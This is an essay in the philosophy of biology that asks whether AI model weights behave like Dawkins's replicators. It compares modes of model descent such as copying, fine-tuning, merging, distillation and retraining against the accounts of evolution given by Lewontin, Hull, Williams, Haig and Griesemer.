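# Are AI model weights replicators? The objections from theories of evolution without replicators

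## Replicators, conditions for evolution, and how one AI model descends from another

In evolutionary theory, a replicator is an entity that passes on its structure largely intact through successive copyings. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a generalization of the gene, and held that evolution by natural selection requires replicators. A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, which a computer can copy exactly any number of times. Some people therefore take a weight-centered view, describing competition among AI models as competition among stored sets of weights, which play the role Dawkins gave to genes. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over whether evolution needs replicators, and most of their arguments against the central place of genes also apply to weights.

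Biologists also disagree about how close AI has come to evolving in Darwin's sense. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, it explains how AI agents may soon lead to systems that meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the three had overstated how close such systems are. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry 2026) relies partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures. Who is right depends a good deal on which criteria one uses and what one takes to be evolving.

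### One company, three uses of a model

A language model is a program that produces text. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. The company training the model saves the weights at intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and a stored copy of the weights is a weight file. A deployment is a checkpoint put into use with particular settings, safeguards and users. A single checkpoint can serve several deployments. For example, a chat assistant and a coding tool may run on the same weights but behave quite differently.

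Suppose the company does three things in one year. It copies the weight file to several thousand machines to serve more users. It fine-tunes one copy, which means training it further, on legal documents. And it trains a successor starting from random numbers, using much of the old data and an improved version of the old training code. Which of these is evolution, and what is evolving?

Copying alone leaves every copy like the last, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of models that produce the programs that copy them, states that a perfect copy does not evolve. But if a rival's file sits on only a few hundred machines, the copying has changed the proportions of the two kinds of file, and biologists look for selection in such shifts. The legal model is a plainer case of descent with modification. The successor is harder to classify because it may closely resemble the old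 model in tone, skills and failings, although no number in its file came from the old file. It is a descendant of the old model if we count products, but not if we count weight files.

### Five ways for a model to descend from another

| Mode of descent | What passes from parent to offspring | Are any weights copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The complete set of weights | Yes, all of them, unchanged |
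| Fine-tuning | The complete set of weights, as a starting point | Yes, but further training then shifts them |
| Merging | A combination, often an average, of the weights of two or more parents | In combined form; a given number may match no parent |
| Distillation | Outputs of the parent, which serve as training material | No |
| Retraining from scratch | A training recipe, a body of data, or both | No |

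The best public record of descent is Hugging Face, the largest open repository of models, where people who upload a model can name the one they built it from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these entries to trace family trees in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree, which starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, spans five generations and contains 146 derivatives. Five of Granite's eighteen children are fine-tunes, and the other thirteen are quantizations, copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. The paper also found more widely that quantizations are much less likely than fine-tunes to have children, so the lines of descent in this record continue mainly through models that training has altered.

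Merging, unlike copying a file, can give a model weights that neither parent had. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, a plain average gives the offspring 0.4. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reports thousands of merged checkpoints, some of which have topped public leaderboards, though Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than the other derivatives they recorded. Not every pair of models can be merged. In Gilestro's experiments, lineages that had learned conflicting conventions lost the ability to merge, while those that had merely drifted apart kept it.

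In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model and trains another to produce similar ones. The two models can differ in their number of weights and internal layout. The offspring model can learn only from the answers the developer collected, which is why Gilestro treats each generation as a finite sample of the one before, with rare abilities disappearing first.

When a model is retrained from scratch, only the recipe and the data link it to its predecessor. A recipe includes the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the code that runs them. The research institute Ai2 built the largest model in its OLMo 2 family this way. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page describes the 32B model (32 billion weights) as a scaled-up use of the recipe behind the 7B and 13B models. In practice, the modes of descent overlap. A successor trained from random weights may learn partly from text that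 its predecessor wrote, in which case it descends by both recipe and distillation.

An experimenter can also choose which of these things to make hereditary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes two setups. In the first, offspring inherit a string of text, and each generation rebuilds its weights from that string by training. In the second, offspring inherit the weights, with mutations, and each model produces its own string, a program that copies the weights. An error in that program can harm the model's performance or the way it builds its offspring, but the offspring do not inherit the error. Weights are therefore something like the body in the first setup and the genome in the second, so their role depends on how the next generation is produced.

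### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard short statement of what evolution by natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions on a population:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Differences in reproductive success: members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, depending on the environment.
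3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Philosophers have since found cases that do not fit, and Godfrey-Smith (2007) warns in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the usual formulations are open to counterexamples. These formulations are still the common starting point.

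Lewontin's heredity condition requires only a correlation between parents and offspring. He specified no mechanism, and remarked that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from Mendelian genes, the cytoplasm of the cell or culture. He also applied his conditions to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, from molecules up to species. One of his examples comes from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, where strands of RNA multiplied in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that slowed the copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its environment. Something other than the RNA did the copying, just as something other than a weight file does the copying in a data center. Selection also doesn't require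 scarcity, since two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000) that evolution needs only enough heredity to make parent and offspring more alike, in the traits that affect reproduction, than two members of the population picked at random. Laufer and colleagues in effect ran a test of this kind on Hugging Face. They compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its license, languages and task, and found that members of one family are more alike than random pairs. Uploaders supply these data, which don't cover the model's weights or behavior, so the finding is indirect evidence of heredity in anything that affects a model's success.

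The same comparison found that two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because siblings would differ from each other by two sets of errors but from the parent by only one. People who fine-tune models evidently push them in similar directions, for instance toward English and away from support for many languages.

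Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, however, and they allow offspring to inherit what a parent has learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and fine-tuning makes it routine. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically compares populations that inherit fixed behavior with populations that inherit learning, both of which evolve by Lewontin's definition. When inherited behavior is fixed, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behavior starts out rare, since selection can only spread individuals that already have it. When learning is inherited, adaptation no longer depends in this way on the starting mix of behaviors.

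### Dawkins's replicators and Hull's interactors

Dawkins began from the entities and not from the population. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains, he gave replicators three basic properties:

- Longevity: the type lasts a long time in the form of copies. No single molecule of DNA lasts long, and a gene gives up half its substance at each replication. The sequence persists.
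- Fecundity: the replicator gives rise to many copies.
- Copy-fidelity: the copies are accurate, and errors are rare.

These properties explain why Dawkins chose genes over organisms as replicators. In a sexual species, each generation breaks up the parents' chromosomes and recombines the pieces, so only fairly short stretches of DNA survive intact for long, and a whole animal never does. In asexual species, Dawkins was willing to count the entire genome as one replicator, but not the organism, because an organism cannot pass on changes to its bodily structure. He called organisms vehicles, which carry the replicators and help them increase in number.

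Critics objected that selection never acts on genes directly. Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1977 that it can act only on whole organisms, since a predator catches or misses the organism. The philosopher David Hull saw that Dawkins and Gould were using "unit of selection" to mean different things. Dawkins meant the thing that lasts through many generations, and Gould meant the thing that lives or dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Hull also noticed that replicators have two roles in Dawkins's theory. They make copies of themselves, and they affect their own survival through the bodies and behavior they help to produce. In 1980 Hull gave the two roles separate names. A replicator, in his 1988 wording, is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is an entity that interacts with its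 environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators are copied more than others.

In the textbook example, dark moths survived better than pale ones in polluted districts where soot had blackened the trees. The moth is the interactor and the gene for dark color is the replicator, and asking which of them is *the* unit of selection is muddled. The corresponding proposal for AI is that the weight file is the replicator and the deployment, which users praise or abandon, is the interactor.

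Unlike Dawkins, Hull accepted whole asexual organisms as replicators, so that one entity can fill both roles. Hull's 1980 definition required a replicator to pass on its structure "directly", but he had dropped that word by 1988. Godfrey-Smith points out that the later definition allows structure to pass through some other form on its way to the next generation. That could matter for distillation, where whatever the offspring model inherits has first taken the form of text.

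### Whether the three conditions are enough

Dawkins holds that evolution by natural selection requires replicators. According to Lewontin, a population that meets the three conditions will evolve whether or not anything in it replicates. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Lewontin and considers the importance of replicators on Earth contingent.

A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how little copying selection can get by with. Take two asexual individuals, one of size 0.75 and one of size 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, with an average of 0.85. The larger has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.9. Biologists measure heritability, written h², as the slope of offspring size against parent size:

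h² = (0.9 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2

A value of 1 would mean that parents' differences reappear in full, on average, among their offspring. Here only a fifth of the difference reappears, and only two of the seven offspring match their parent. Average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. This small rise comes from selection, because the average would have stayed at 0.875 if the parents had left equal numbers of offspring.

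A defender of replicators can answer that this is not a pure case of selection. Imperfect inheritance, much like mutation, introduces variation that selection did not produce, and perfect replication shows what selection would do on its own. That seems fair, but a defender who says this is treating replication as an idealization, useful for separating one cause of change from another, and giving up the claim that evolution requires it.

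Whether evolution requires a replicator affects how we classify the company's successor model. On Lewontin's conditions, which don't require one, the model can belong to an evolving population if successors resemble their predecessors more than they resemble other models, and if a model's success affects how many successors people build from its recipe. If evolution does require a replicator, something must have come through the retraining largely intact. The old weights did not, but the training code and data may have, in which case the weight file is more like an organism, such as the moth, than like a gene.

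## The case for treating weights as replicators

No philosopher or biologist appears to have published a full defense of the weight-centered view. The clearest statement of a similar view is bturtel's Substack essay *Darwin's LLMs*, which applies Dawkins's definition to language models and concludes that they either are replicators or contain them. But the essay identifies the replicators as traits and "patterns of weights" that lead people to copy a model, rather than the weight file, and it treats the model as a whole as their vehicle.

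Other papers use the idea as a working assumption. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose that governance should "treat model variants as genetic material". *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), an engineering paper, uses "crossover" for merging weights and "mutation" for making small random changes to them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that studies of AI self-replication have also treated copying weights as replication.

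Other authors choose a different counterpart for the gene. Gilestro treats items of knowledge as the counterparts of gene variants. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models the spread of beliefs and cites Dawkins on memes, his term for units of culture that spread by imitation. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, lists the trained model, with all its weights, as the organism. None of these works argues at length for its choice, so a strong case for treating the weight file as a replicator has to be reconstructed, mostly from Dawkins, George Williams (a biologist whose work Dawkins built on) and David Haig (a more recent defender of both).

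### Longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity

Weight files have Dawkins's three properties of a good replicator, longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity, to an unusual degree. A conversation with a model may last ten minutes, while the file behind it can serve users for months and sit in storage for years. One file can be copied to thousands of machines in a day, and bturtel notes that the most popular language models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads. Cells make occasional errors in copying DNA even with their repair machinery, but a computer can compare a copied file with the original and discard the copy if a single bit differs.

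Dawkins compared genes to computer files. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he described drifting willow seeds as a rain of programs and insisted that he meant this literally, writing that it could not be plainer if it were "raining floppy disks". On this view, a gene's sequence matters regardless of the material that carries it, and a weight file consists entirely of a sequence.

RNA and DNA also need something else to copy them, so a critic's objection that a file needs a person or a program to copy it would count against them too. Spiegelman's RNA needed a copying enzyme, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no biologist has ever held that a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start replicating on its own.

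Perfect copying is a bigger problem for this view, because exact copies do not evolve. Its defenders have to treat fine-tuning as the source of new variants, much as mutation supplies new genes. That seems acceptable, since Dawkins required only that copying errors be rare.

Having these properties does not show much, because Dawkins's broad definition includes even a photocopied page. The replicators that matter for evolution are those he called active and germ-line. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, and a germ-line replicator can have descendants without limit. A weight file is active if people copy it because of how the model behaves. Whether it is germ-line depends on the copy. The copy in the company's archive is more like a gene in an egg, since engineers make new copies and start new fine-tunes from it. A copy in a serving machine's memory is like a gene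 in a skin cell, and it disappears when the machine shuts down.

### Why a whole file can count as one unit

Dawkins set no fixed size for a replicator, so size alone doesn't rule out a weight file, which may hold hundreds of billions of numbers. A gene is a short stretch of DNA, but he also accepted the entire genome of an asexual organism because no recombination breaks it up. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had said much the same in 1930. Ordinary copying and fine-tuning both start from a complete file, so on this reasoning the complete file is the replicator.

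*The strategic gene* (Haig 2012) uses linkage disequilibrium to judge when two stretches of DNA, X and Y, can be treated as one gene. They are in linkage disequilibrium if they occur together more or less often than chance would predict, so that P(XY) ≠ P(X)P(Y). The stronger the association, the more sense it makes to treat them as one gene. Suppose a population has 60 copies of weight file A and 40 of file B, and let X and Y be blocks of weights found only in A. Each block is in 60 percent of the copies. If the blocks were distributed independently, they would occur together in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. They occur together in 60 percent because files are copied whole. Users who prefer A to B therefore cannot favor X without favoring Y, even if only X is useful.

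Haig extends the idea to grey squirrels, which have displaced red squirrels from most British forests. The two species don't interbreed, so all parts of the red squirrel's genome became rarer together. In the same way, when a company moves its users from one model to an unrelated successor, all of the old model's weights become rarer together.

This reasoning also counts against bturtel's smaller units. If a pattern of weights is never copied without the rest of its file, selection cannot act on it separately. Adapters are an exception. These small sets of extra weights adjust a model for a particular task, and people can store and share them separately. But an adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on, so the two remain closely associated.

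Merging is harder to accommodate because averaging two weight files changes their numbers, and replicators in Dawkins's sense do not blend when they replicate. Biological crossover, by contrast, exchanges stretches of DNA that stay intact, which is why short genes can survive it. A defender can say that a merge begins a new replicator, but can hardly say that the parents' files survive in it.

Godfrey-Smith objected in 2009 that evolutionary change happens in populations of definite, countable things, and that genes without sharp boundaries are at best marginal cases. A million bacteria with a few thousand genes each have a few billion genes in total, but that total depends on where one draws the boundaries between genes. Haig replies that this calculation multiplies two different counts. The few thousand are kinds of gene, and their number is vague. The million is the number of copies of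 each kind, which is the size of the evolving population, and it stays the same wherever one draws the boundaries. By the same reasoning, 1,000 copies of a file with 7 billion weights make a population of 1,000, whether we regard the file as one replicator or as many.

That reply works if people agree on what counts as a copy. They may not agree for weight files, since it is unclear how to count a backup that nobody opens or a copy spread over eight chips. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) avoids this difficulty by treating each AI instance, defined as a fixed quantity of computing power, as an individual, so its population size measures computation rather than files.

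### What a conversation leaves unchanged

A lizard that loses its tail doesn't have tailless young, which is one reason Dawkins denied that organisms are replicators. Losing the tail doesn't change the cells that carry heredity, because they are separated from the rest of the body by what biologists call the Weismann barrier.

Deployed models ordinarily have a similar barrier. A user may teach a model an invented word, correct its mistakes or argue it out of an opinion, and the model will respond accordingly for the rest of the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so these changes don't carry over to the next user's conversation. In a related result, Dalla Riva proves that when a model's weights are frozen, learning within a conversation does not enlarge the set of situations the model can tell apart. It can only help the model make better use of distinctions it could already draw.

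Some changes acquired in use can cross the barrier. Dalla Riva distinguishes models that run on different weights for different tasks, written θ + Δθ, where θ is the shared weights and Δθ is a task-specific adjustment, such as an adapter. If the company deletes the adapter after the task, the biological parallel is the immune system, in which certain cells mutate rapidly and the body multiplies those that recognize an infection, but almost all of these improvements are lost when the animal dies. If the company merges the adapter into the weights that it archives and builds on, the change becomes hereditary.

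Companies can also collect conversations and train the next checkpoint on them, which is the kind of Lamarckian inheritance that Lo and Zhao study. A defender may answer that the barrier between experience and inheritance is imperfect in biology too, since some chemical modifications of DNA pass from parent to offspring, and that what a model learns in use still has to enter a weight file before descendants can inherit it by copying. Both points are true, but unlike an animal, which can't decide to write its experience into its genes, a company can remove the barrier around its model by changing its training schedule.

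### Williams's evolutionary gene

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams offered a standard for how much a replicator can change and still be a replicator. He defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as hereditary information subject to a selection bias, for or against it, "several or many times its rate of endogenous change", which in ordinary genetics is the mutation rate. The definition doesn't mention DNA, so anything hereditary can qualify if selection changes its frequency much faster than alteration destroys it.

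Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, each start with 10 percent of the copies in their own markets. People favor both, so each one's copies increase by 5 percent a week relative to its rivals. A's owner leaves it unchanged for six months, though a few customers modify their copies. B's owner fine-tunes it every week and replaces every copy with the new version.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
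| Selection bias per week | 5% | 5% |
| Copies altered per week | 0.1% | 100% |
| Bias divided by rate of change | 50 | 0.05 |
| Original file's share of copies after 26 weeks | About 28% | 0% |

A clearly passes Williams's test. Its advantage compounds for half a year, and the same file that people favored at the start benefits at the end. B fails because no version lasts long enough for a 5 percent advantage to matter. At best, a version could go from 10 percent of the copies to about 10.4 percent before the company replaced it.

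I think the more promising way for B's defender to save the weight-centered view is to choose a unit smaller than the whole weight file. If the weekly fine-tuning leaves nine tenths of the weights untouched, that part lasts as long as A does and might pass the test. The defender would then have to show that people favor B because of the unchanged part. The defender can't argue that fine-tuning isn't endogenous because it comes from outside, since radiation comes from outside too, and biologists count the changes it causes in genes as mutations. B's successive versions may also form an evolving line under Lewontin's conditions, but the weight file would not be the replicator in it.

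### Weights as makers of difference

A model's politeness depends on its training, prompts, safeguards and the user's words, so nobody can point to weights that produce it alone. Geneticists faced the same problem. Alfred Sturtevant wrote in 1915 that a gene for pink eyes in flies is only a gene that distinguishes a pink-eyed fly from a normal one, since many other genes help to make the eye. Haig builds on this idea by defining a gene's phenotype as whatever differs between having that gene and having some stated alternative. The gene's environment is then everything the two alternatives share, including the rest of the body.

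These definitions apply easily to weights. Suppose a company runs two checkpoints with the same instructions, safeguards and mix of users, and one gives more accurate legal advice. Greater accuracy is part of the phenotype of its weights relative to the other's, and everything else is environment. The effect may vary with the setting, so the same difference in weights may help lawyers and have no effect on programmers. The difference is also present in every copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* says that a failure of shared weights can affect all the instances of a lineage at once.

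We could leave weights out and say that users select among models with different heritable traits. Haig answers the corresponding point about genes by arguing that selection changes a population only if the causes of the differences in success are themselves heritable. In his example, birth weight is heritable and heavier babies survive more often. The genetic differences in birth weight may still have no effect on survival, if better living conditions for some mothers make their babies both heavier and more likely to survive. Selection then appears to favor heavier babies, but the next generation is no heavier.

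The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose the richest companies both advertise heavily and set their assistants to answer at length, and users respond to the advertising. Deployments giving longer answers would then attract more users, but weights that favor long answers would gain nothing from that tendency. If fine-tuned models also inherit the tendency from their parents, someone might wrongly predict that answers will keep getting longer. They would catch the error by asking what difference the weights make.

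This is a good reason to look for the heritable cause of success, though that cause need not be the weights. A company can also make an exact copy of a system prompt (the standing instructions it gives to a model) and reuse it with the next checkpoint. Haig allows that other determinants of difference could have their own phenotypes and environments. Sterelny and Kitcher defended the gene's-eye view on similar grounds in 1988, and critics replied that such descriptions only record the results of selection.

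### Scattered copies as one strategist

If weight files are like genes, the thing that competes could be a single copy or all the copies together. Dawkins wrote that the selfish gene is all the replicas of a particular bit of DNA throughout the world. Haig thinks this definition is too broad, because it implies that a gene carried by every member of a species should make them all kind to one another, which does not happen. Counting only a single physical copy would be too narrow, because a gene in a muscle cell leaves no descendants of its own.

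Haig's strategic gene falls between the two. It is a set of copies of one gene, made up of actors, which produce some effect, and recipients, which the effect makes more likely to be replicated. In a fish whose larvae scatter in open water, the actors are in the body's ordinary cells and the recipients are in its eggs or sperm. The set includes only the copies inside that fish, because the other fish it meets later are no more likely than chance to carry the same gene.

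Mice that huddle for warmth show how the boundary can move. When the mice are strangers, the heat each one gives off benefits its neighbors' genes at random, so this benefit does not affect selection. In a litter, some neighbors carry copies of the same gene, and the set extends across several bodies. Haig therefore predicts that genes inherited from fathers will favor producing less heat, because a litter with several fathers contains more competing sets of genes from the fathers than from the mother, and larger groups are worse at providing shared goods. There is evidence that genes inherited from fathers do inhibit heat production in the fat tissue responsible for it.

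The counterpart for weights would be a set of copies linked by the effects of running them. If only one company can serve a model, the copies answering users are the actors and the archived file is the recipient, because satisfied users give the company a reason to make more copies from that file. A copy that runs a free demonstration may earn nothing and be deleted the same evening, yet still make further copying of the archived file more likely by bringing in customers. If the demonstration only persuades people to try AI in general, it helps the files of competing models just as much.

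The boundary is less clear for a model that anyone can download. If a hospital's good results lead other hospitals to download the same file, the hospital's copies and the public file belong to one set. But if the hospital keeps its results private, its copies affect only its own future choices, and the set includes only those copies. Two identical files could therefore belong to different strategists.

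In 2011, the biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch rejected this kind of definition for genes, arguing that a diffuse cloud of related copies is a statistical object and that it is hard to see how it could cause anything. Their objection is weaker when a company knows where all the copies of its weights are than when the copies are on thousands of private computers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* similarly treats instances as separate individuals in its main model, and considers the extreme case where all the instances of a lineage act together only in an appendix.

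Calling a set of copies a strategist doesn't imply that the model has plans, or that replication makes AI selfish. Haig counts an effect as a gene's function only if the gene outcompeted variants without that effect. To call a model's friendly tone a function of its weights, one would need to find other weights that people stopped copying because their tone was less friendly. Haig regards his framework and its rivals as aids to thinking about evolution, and doesn't claim that his is superior.

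## Griesemer: reproduction needs material overlap and development

Dawkins's definition of a replicator doesn't specify how copies are made. The weight-centered view depends on this, since its defenders can answer that DNA, like a weight file, needs something else to copy it. The philosopher James Griesemer thinks a theory of evolution should begin with the process that produces one generation from another. He defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). An entity that reproduces this way is a reproducer.

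### The definition applied to a dividing cell

Cell division is multiplication because one cell becomes two. It also involves material overlap, since everything the two new cells start with was part of the old cell. Material overlap requires only that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. A propagule is the piece of the parent that starts the offspring. Griesemer explains in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (2000) that the parent hands over organized parts that already work, rather than raw material for the offspring to shape.

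The last part of the definition is developmental capacity. A new cell usually can't divide until it has grown, extended its membrane and copied its chromosomes. Griesemer defines development, at its minimum, as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. A reproducer therefore makes offspring that can develop the capacity to make offspring of the same sort.

Cutting a loaf of bread in half gives multiplication and material overlap, but the halves will never grow and divide. Griesemer also compares a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. The photocopy looks far more like the whole painting, but only the half canvas shares matter with it. His concept of reproduction requires this shared matter but no particular degree of resemblance. Wingless parents can have winged offspring, provided the offspring acquire the capacity to reproduce. A population still needs some heritable variation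 to evolve.

An animal reproduces by means of cells that reproduce, and those cells contain chromosomes that reproduce. This nesting can't go on forever, so at some level the offspring must be able to reproduce as soon as they exist. Griesemer calls this null development. His best candidate is a self-sustaining chemical cycle, in which any member can restart the cycle without first changing its own structure.

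### Heredity, heritability, inheritance and replication

Griesemer separates four terms that biologists often use loosely. Heredity is a relation, which holds when parents and offspring correlate in some trait. Heritability is a capacity, namely a trait's capacity to cause that relation to some degree. (The h² in the earlier example of body sizes is a statistic.) Inheritance is a process that realizes the capacity, and replication is one special kind of inheritance. The processes nest inside one another, each adding a requirement to the one before:

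1. Multiplication: the number of individuals increases.
2. Progeneration, Griesemer's own word: parts of the parent become parts of the offspring.
3. Reproduction: those parts include mechanisms that enable the offspring to develop.
4. Inheritance: the mechanisms are themselves products of evolution.
5. Replication: the evolved mechanisms include a coding system, such as the one that cells use to read DNA.

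Copying fails to qualify at the second step because it multiplies things without transferring parts. Dawkins's account starts with accurate replicators, whereas Griesemer's ends with them. Griesemer has a good reason to put them last. Long genetic sequences pick up errors faster than selection can remove them unless they are copied accurately, and accurate copying takes machinery that only long sequences can specify. So heredity could never have evolved if it had to be accurate from the beginning.

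In these terms, the family resemblance that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face is evidence of heredity. It doesn't settle which process produced the resemblance, and several could have. Griesemer classifies the ways in which the things that organisms depend on can be present again in the next generation:

| Mode | Griesemer's example | A possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Persist | The sun, which outlasts many generations | A data center that trains several generations of models |
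| Develop | The cells of an animal, made anew from material that itself reproduces | None, if models give no matter to their successors |
| Construct | A turtle's nest, made anew from beach sand | A successor trained from random numbers on stored data |
| Return | Daylight, which comes back each morning | Rented chips that serve other customers between training runs |

All four can make one generation resemble the last. Replication isn't in the table because Griesemer regards it as a process that uses some of these resources rather than a way for a resource to reappear.

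### What the informational gene leaves out

Griesemer criticizes the idea of the "informational gene", a gene understood purely as a sequence, whatever carries it. This abstraction lets Darwinian theory cover culture and computers as well as DNA. In a 2005 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer argues that it leaves out too much, because a theory that doesn't refer to concrete mechanisms can't even imply that genes are inside organisms. It can imply only that replicators and vehicles correlate through unspecified causal connections. *The evolution of reproductive characters*, by Cortés-García, Etxeberria and Nuño de la Rosa, also criticizes treating reproduction as copying.

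Griesemer uses a photocopier to show how much copying requires when no matter passes from the original to the copy. Although both sheets are simple, the machine has to hold the whole pattern briefly as electric charge on its drum and then rebuild it on fresh paper. It also depends on repair staff and suppliers of parts. DNA seems to need much less, but only because a parent packs the copying machinery into the egg along with the DNA.

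This is a strong reply to Dawkins's comparison of willow seeds to floppy disks. A willow seed contains living cells that can already read and copy their DNA, while a floppy disk doesn't contain a computer. A weight file is like the disk, because the weights do nothing without software to multiply them in the right order and chips to run that software, and the file contains neither. Griesemer makes the same point about blueprints, which work only if the receiver can already act on them.

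Some philosophers go further and deny genes any special role. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray present developmental systems theory, which holds that selection acts on whole life cycles. They count as inherited any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps to explain why each resembles the last. For example, some North American fire ant colonies have one large queen and others have several small ones, with no significant genetic difference between them. When researchers moved eggs from one kind of colony to the other, the young queens grew to suit the colony that raised them and later founded colonies of that kind. By this standard, if a company's system prompts, tests and instructions to human raters carry over from one model to the next, they are as much a part of a model's inheritance as its weights.

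Griesemer agrees that genes don't control development on their own, but he thinks developmental systems theory has kept the word "replication" but removed its meaning. Griffiths and Gray argued in 1994 that whole life cycles replicate. Griesemer replies that if this means only that the properties of one cycle reappear in the next, the claim adds nothing to the observation that parents and offspring correlate.

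Griffiths and Gray had concluded that no distinction remains between biological and cultural evolution. Griesemer uses material overlap to restore the distinction. He calls evolution among reproducers biological, but other things can evolve non-biologically if they vary and differ in fitness. His definition therefore doesn't rule out evolution among AI models, but classes it as non-biological. He expects non-biological evolution to follow different patterns, because moving matter and sending signals are subject to different limits.

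He also expects it to matter whether the things a population depends on can reproduce. Plants living on sunlight and birds living on plentiful insects may behave in similar ways over a few seasons. Over a longer time, the insects can evolve in response to the birds, but the sun can't respond to the plants.

### The five modes of descent

Exact copying fails the material overlap condition. A computer reads the numbers from one storage device and writes them to another, so no matter passes from the original to the copy. In null development, offspring start with everything they need to reproduce, already in working order. The new file doesn't qualify because it comes without any copying machinery, though a defender might argue that it does because a computer can copy it again immediately.

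The material overlap condition also separates cases that seem alike. If a company keeps its archive on two mirrored drives and mails one to a new data center, part of the old archive becomes a new archive. If the company sends the same numbers over a cable, no matter passes from one archive to the other. Griesemer draws this contrast between mailing floppy disks and using the internet, and says it changes the dynamics. It does change how fast a file can spread, but the new archive inherits the same numbers either way.

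Fine-tuning normally begins with a copy, so it fails for the same reason. If engineers instead overwrite their only copy, the same hardware holds the weights before and after, but they have changed one model without producing a second.

Fine-tuning probably isn't development in Griesemer's minimum sense, which is the acquisition of a *capacity* to reproduce, because a computer can copy a base model as easily as a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning instead affects reproductive success, or how often people choose to copy the file. It resembles growing up in that it can turn a base model, which has learned only to continue a text and is awkward for most people to use, into an assistant that thousands of people want to copy. Training is more plausibly development in experiments where the offspring inherit only a text, because they have no working weights until they are trained.

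When a computer merges two models, it reads both sets of weights and writes the result somewhere else, so neither parent gives the offspring any matter. Merging looks more like sex than plain copying does, but in sex the egg and sperm physically join.

In distillation, the offspring gets only the parent model's answers, not even the parent's weights. The receiver must supply nearly everything else, including a network to train and the software to train it. This is an extreme form of Griesemer's blueprint problem, because a set of answers doesn't specify how to build the model that learns from them.

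A model retrained from scratch is a construction in Griesemer's sense, like the turtle's nest. The same chips and engineers may produce both the old model and the new one, but they were never parts of the old model. They persist from one model to the next as the beach does from one nest to the next.

### Whether a pipeline or a company is the real reproducer

If models don't reproduce in Griesemer's sense, something larger might, such as the training pipeline, meaning the data, code, machines and staff that produce one model after another. A pipeline has the machinery that a weight file lacks. However, it makes models roughly as a factory makes cars, and a model doesn't ordinarily grow into another pipeline. A pipeline that keeps running for years persists, but it reproduces only if it gives rise to a second pipeline.

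A developer organization fits the definition better. When engineers leave one company to found another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021, parts of the parent become parts of the offspring and bring their skills and habits with them. The new company also develops in a fairly literal sense, because it has to raise money, hire people and secure computing power before it can train a large model, let alone give rise to further companies.

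Companies rarely found other companies, whereas the popularity of individual models can change within weeks. If users abandon one checkpoint for another from the same company, the reproduction of companies doesn't explain the change. Companies are real reproducers by Griesemer's definition, but they reproduce on the wrong scale to account for most of what the weight-centered view tries to explain.

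A model could also belong to a reproducing whole without being a reproducer itself. The biologist Paul Rainey argues that major evolutionary transitions, which change what counts as an individual, may begin when a lineage generates new components from within. His two test cases are transmissible cancers and human–AI systems, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). If models became components of this kind, their spread would depend on the success of the people or organizations they belonged to.

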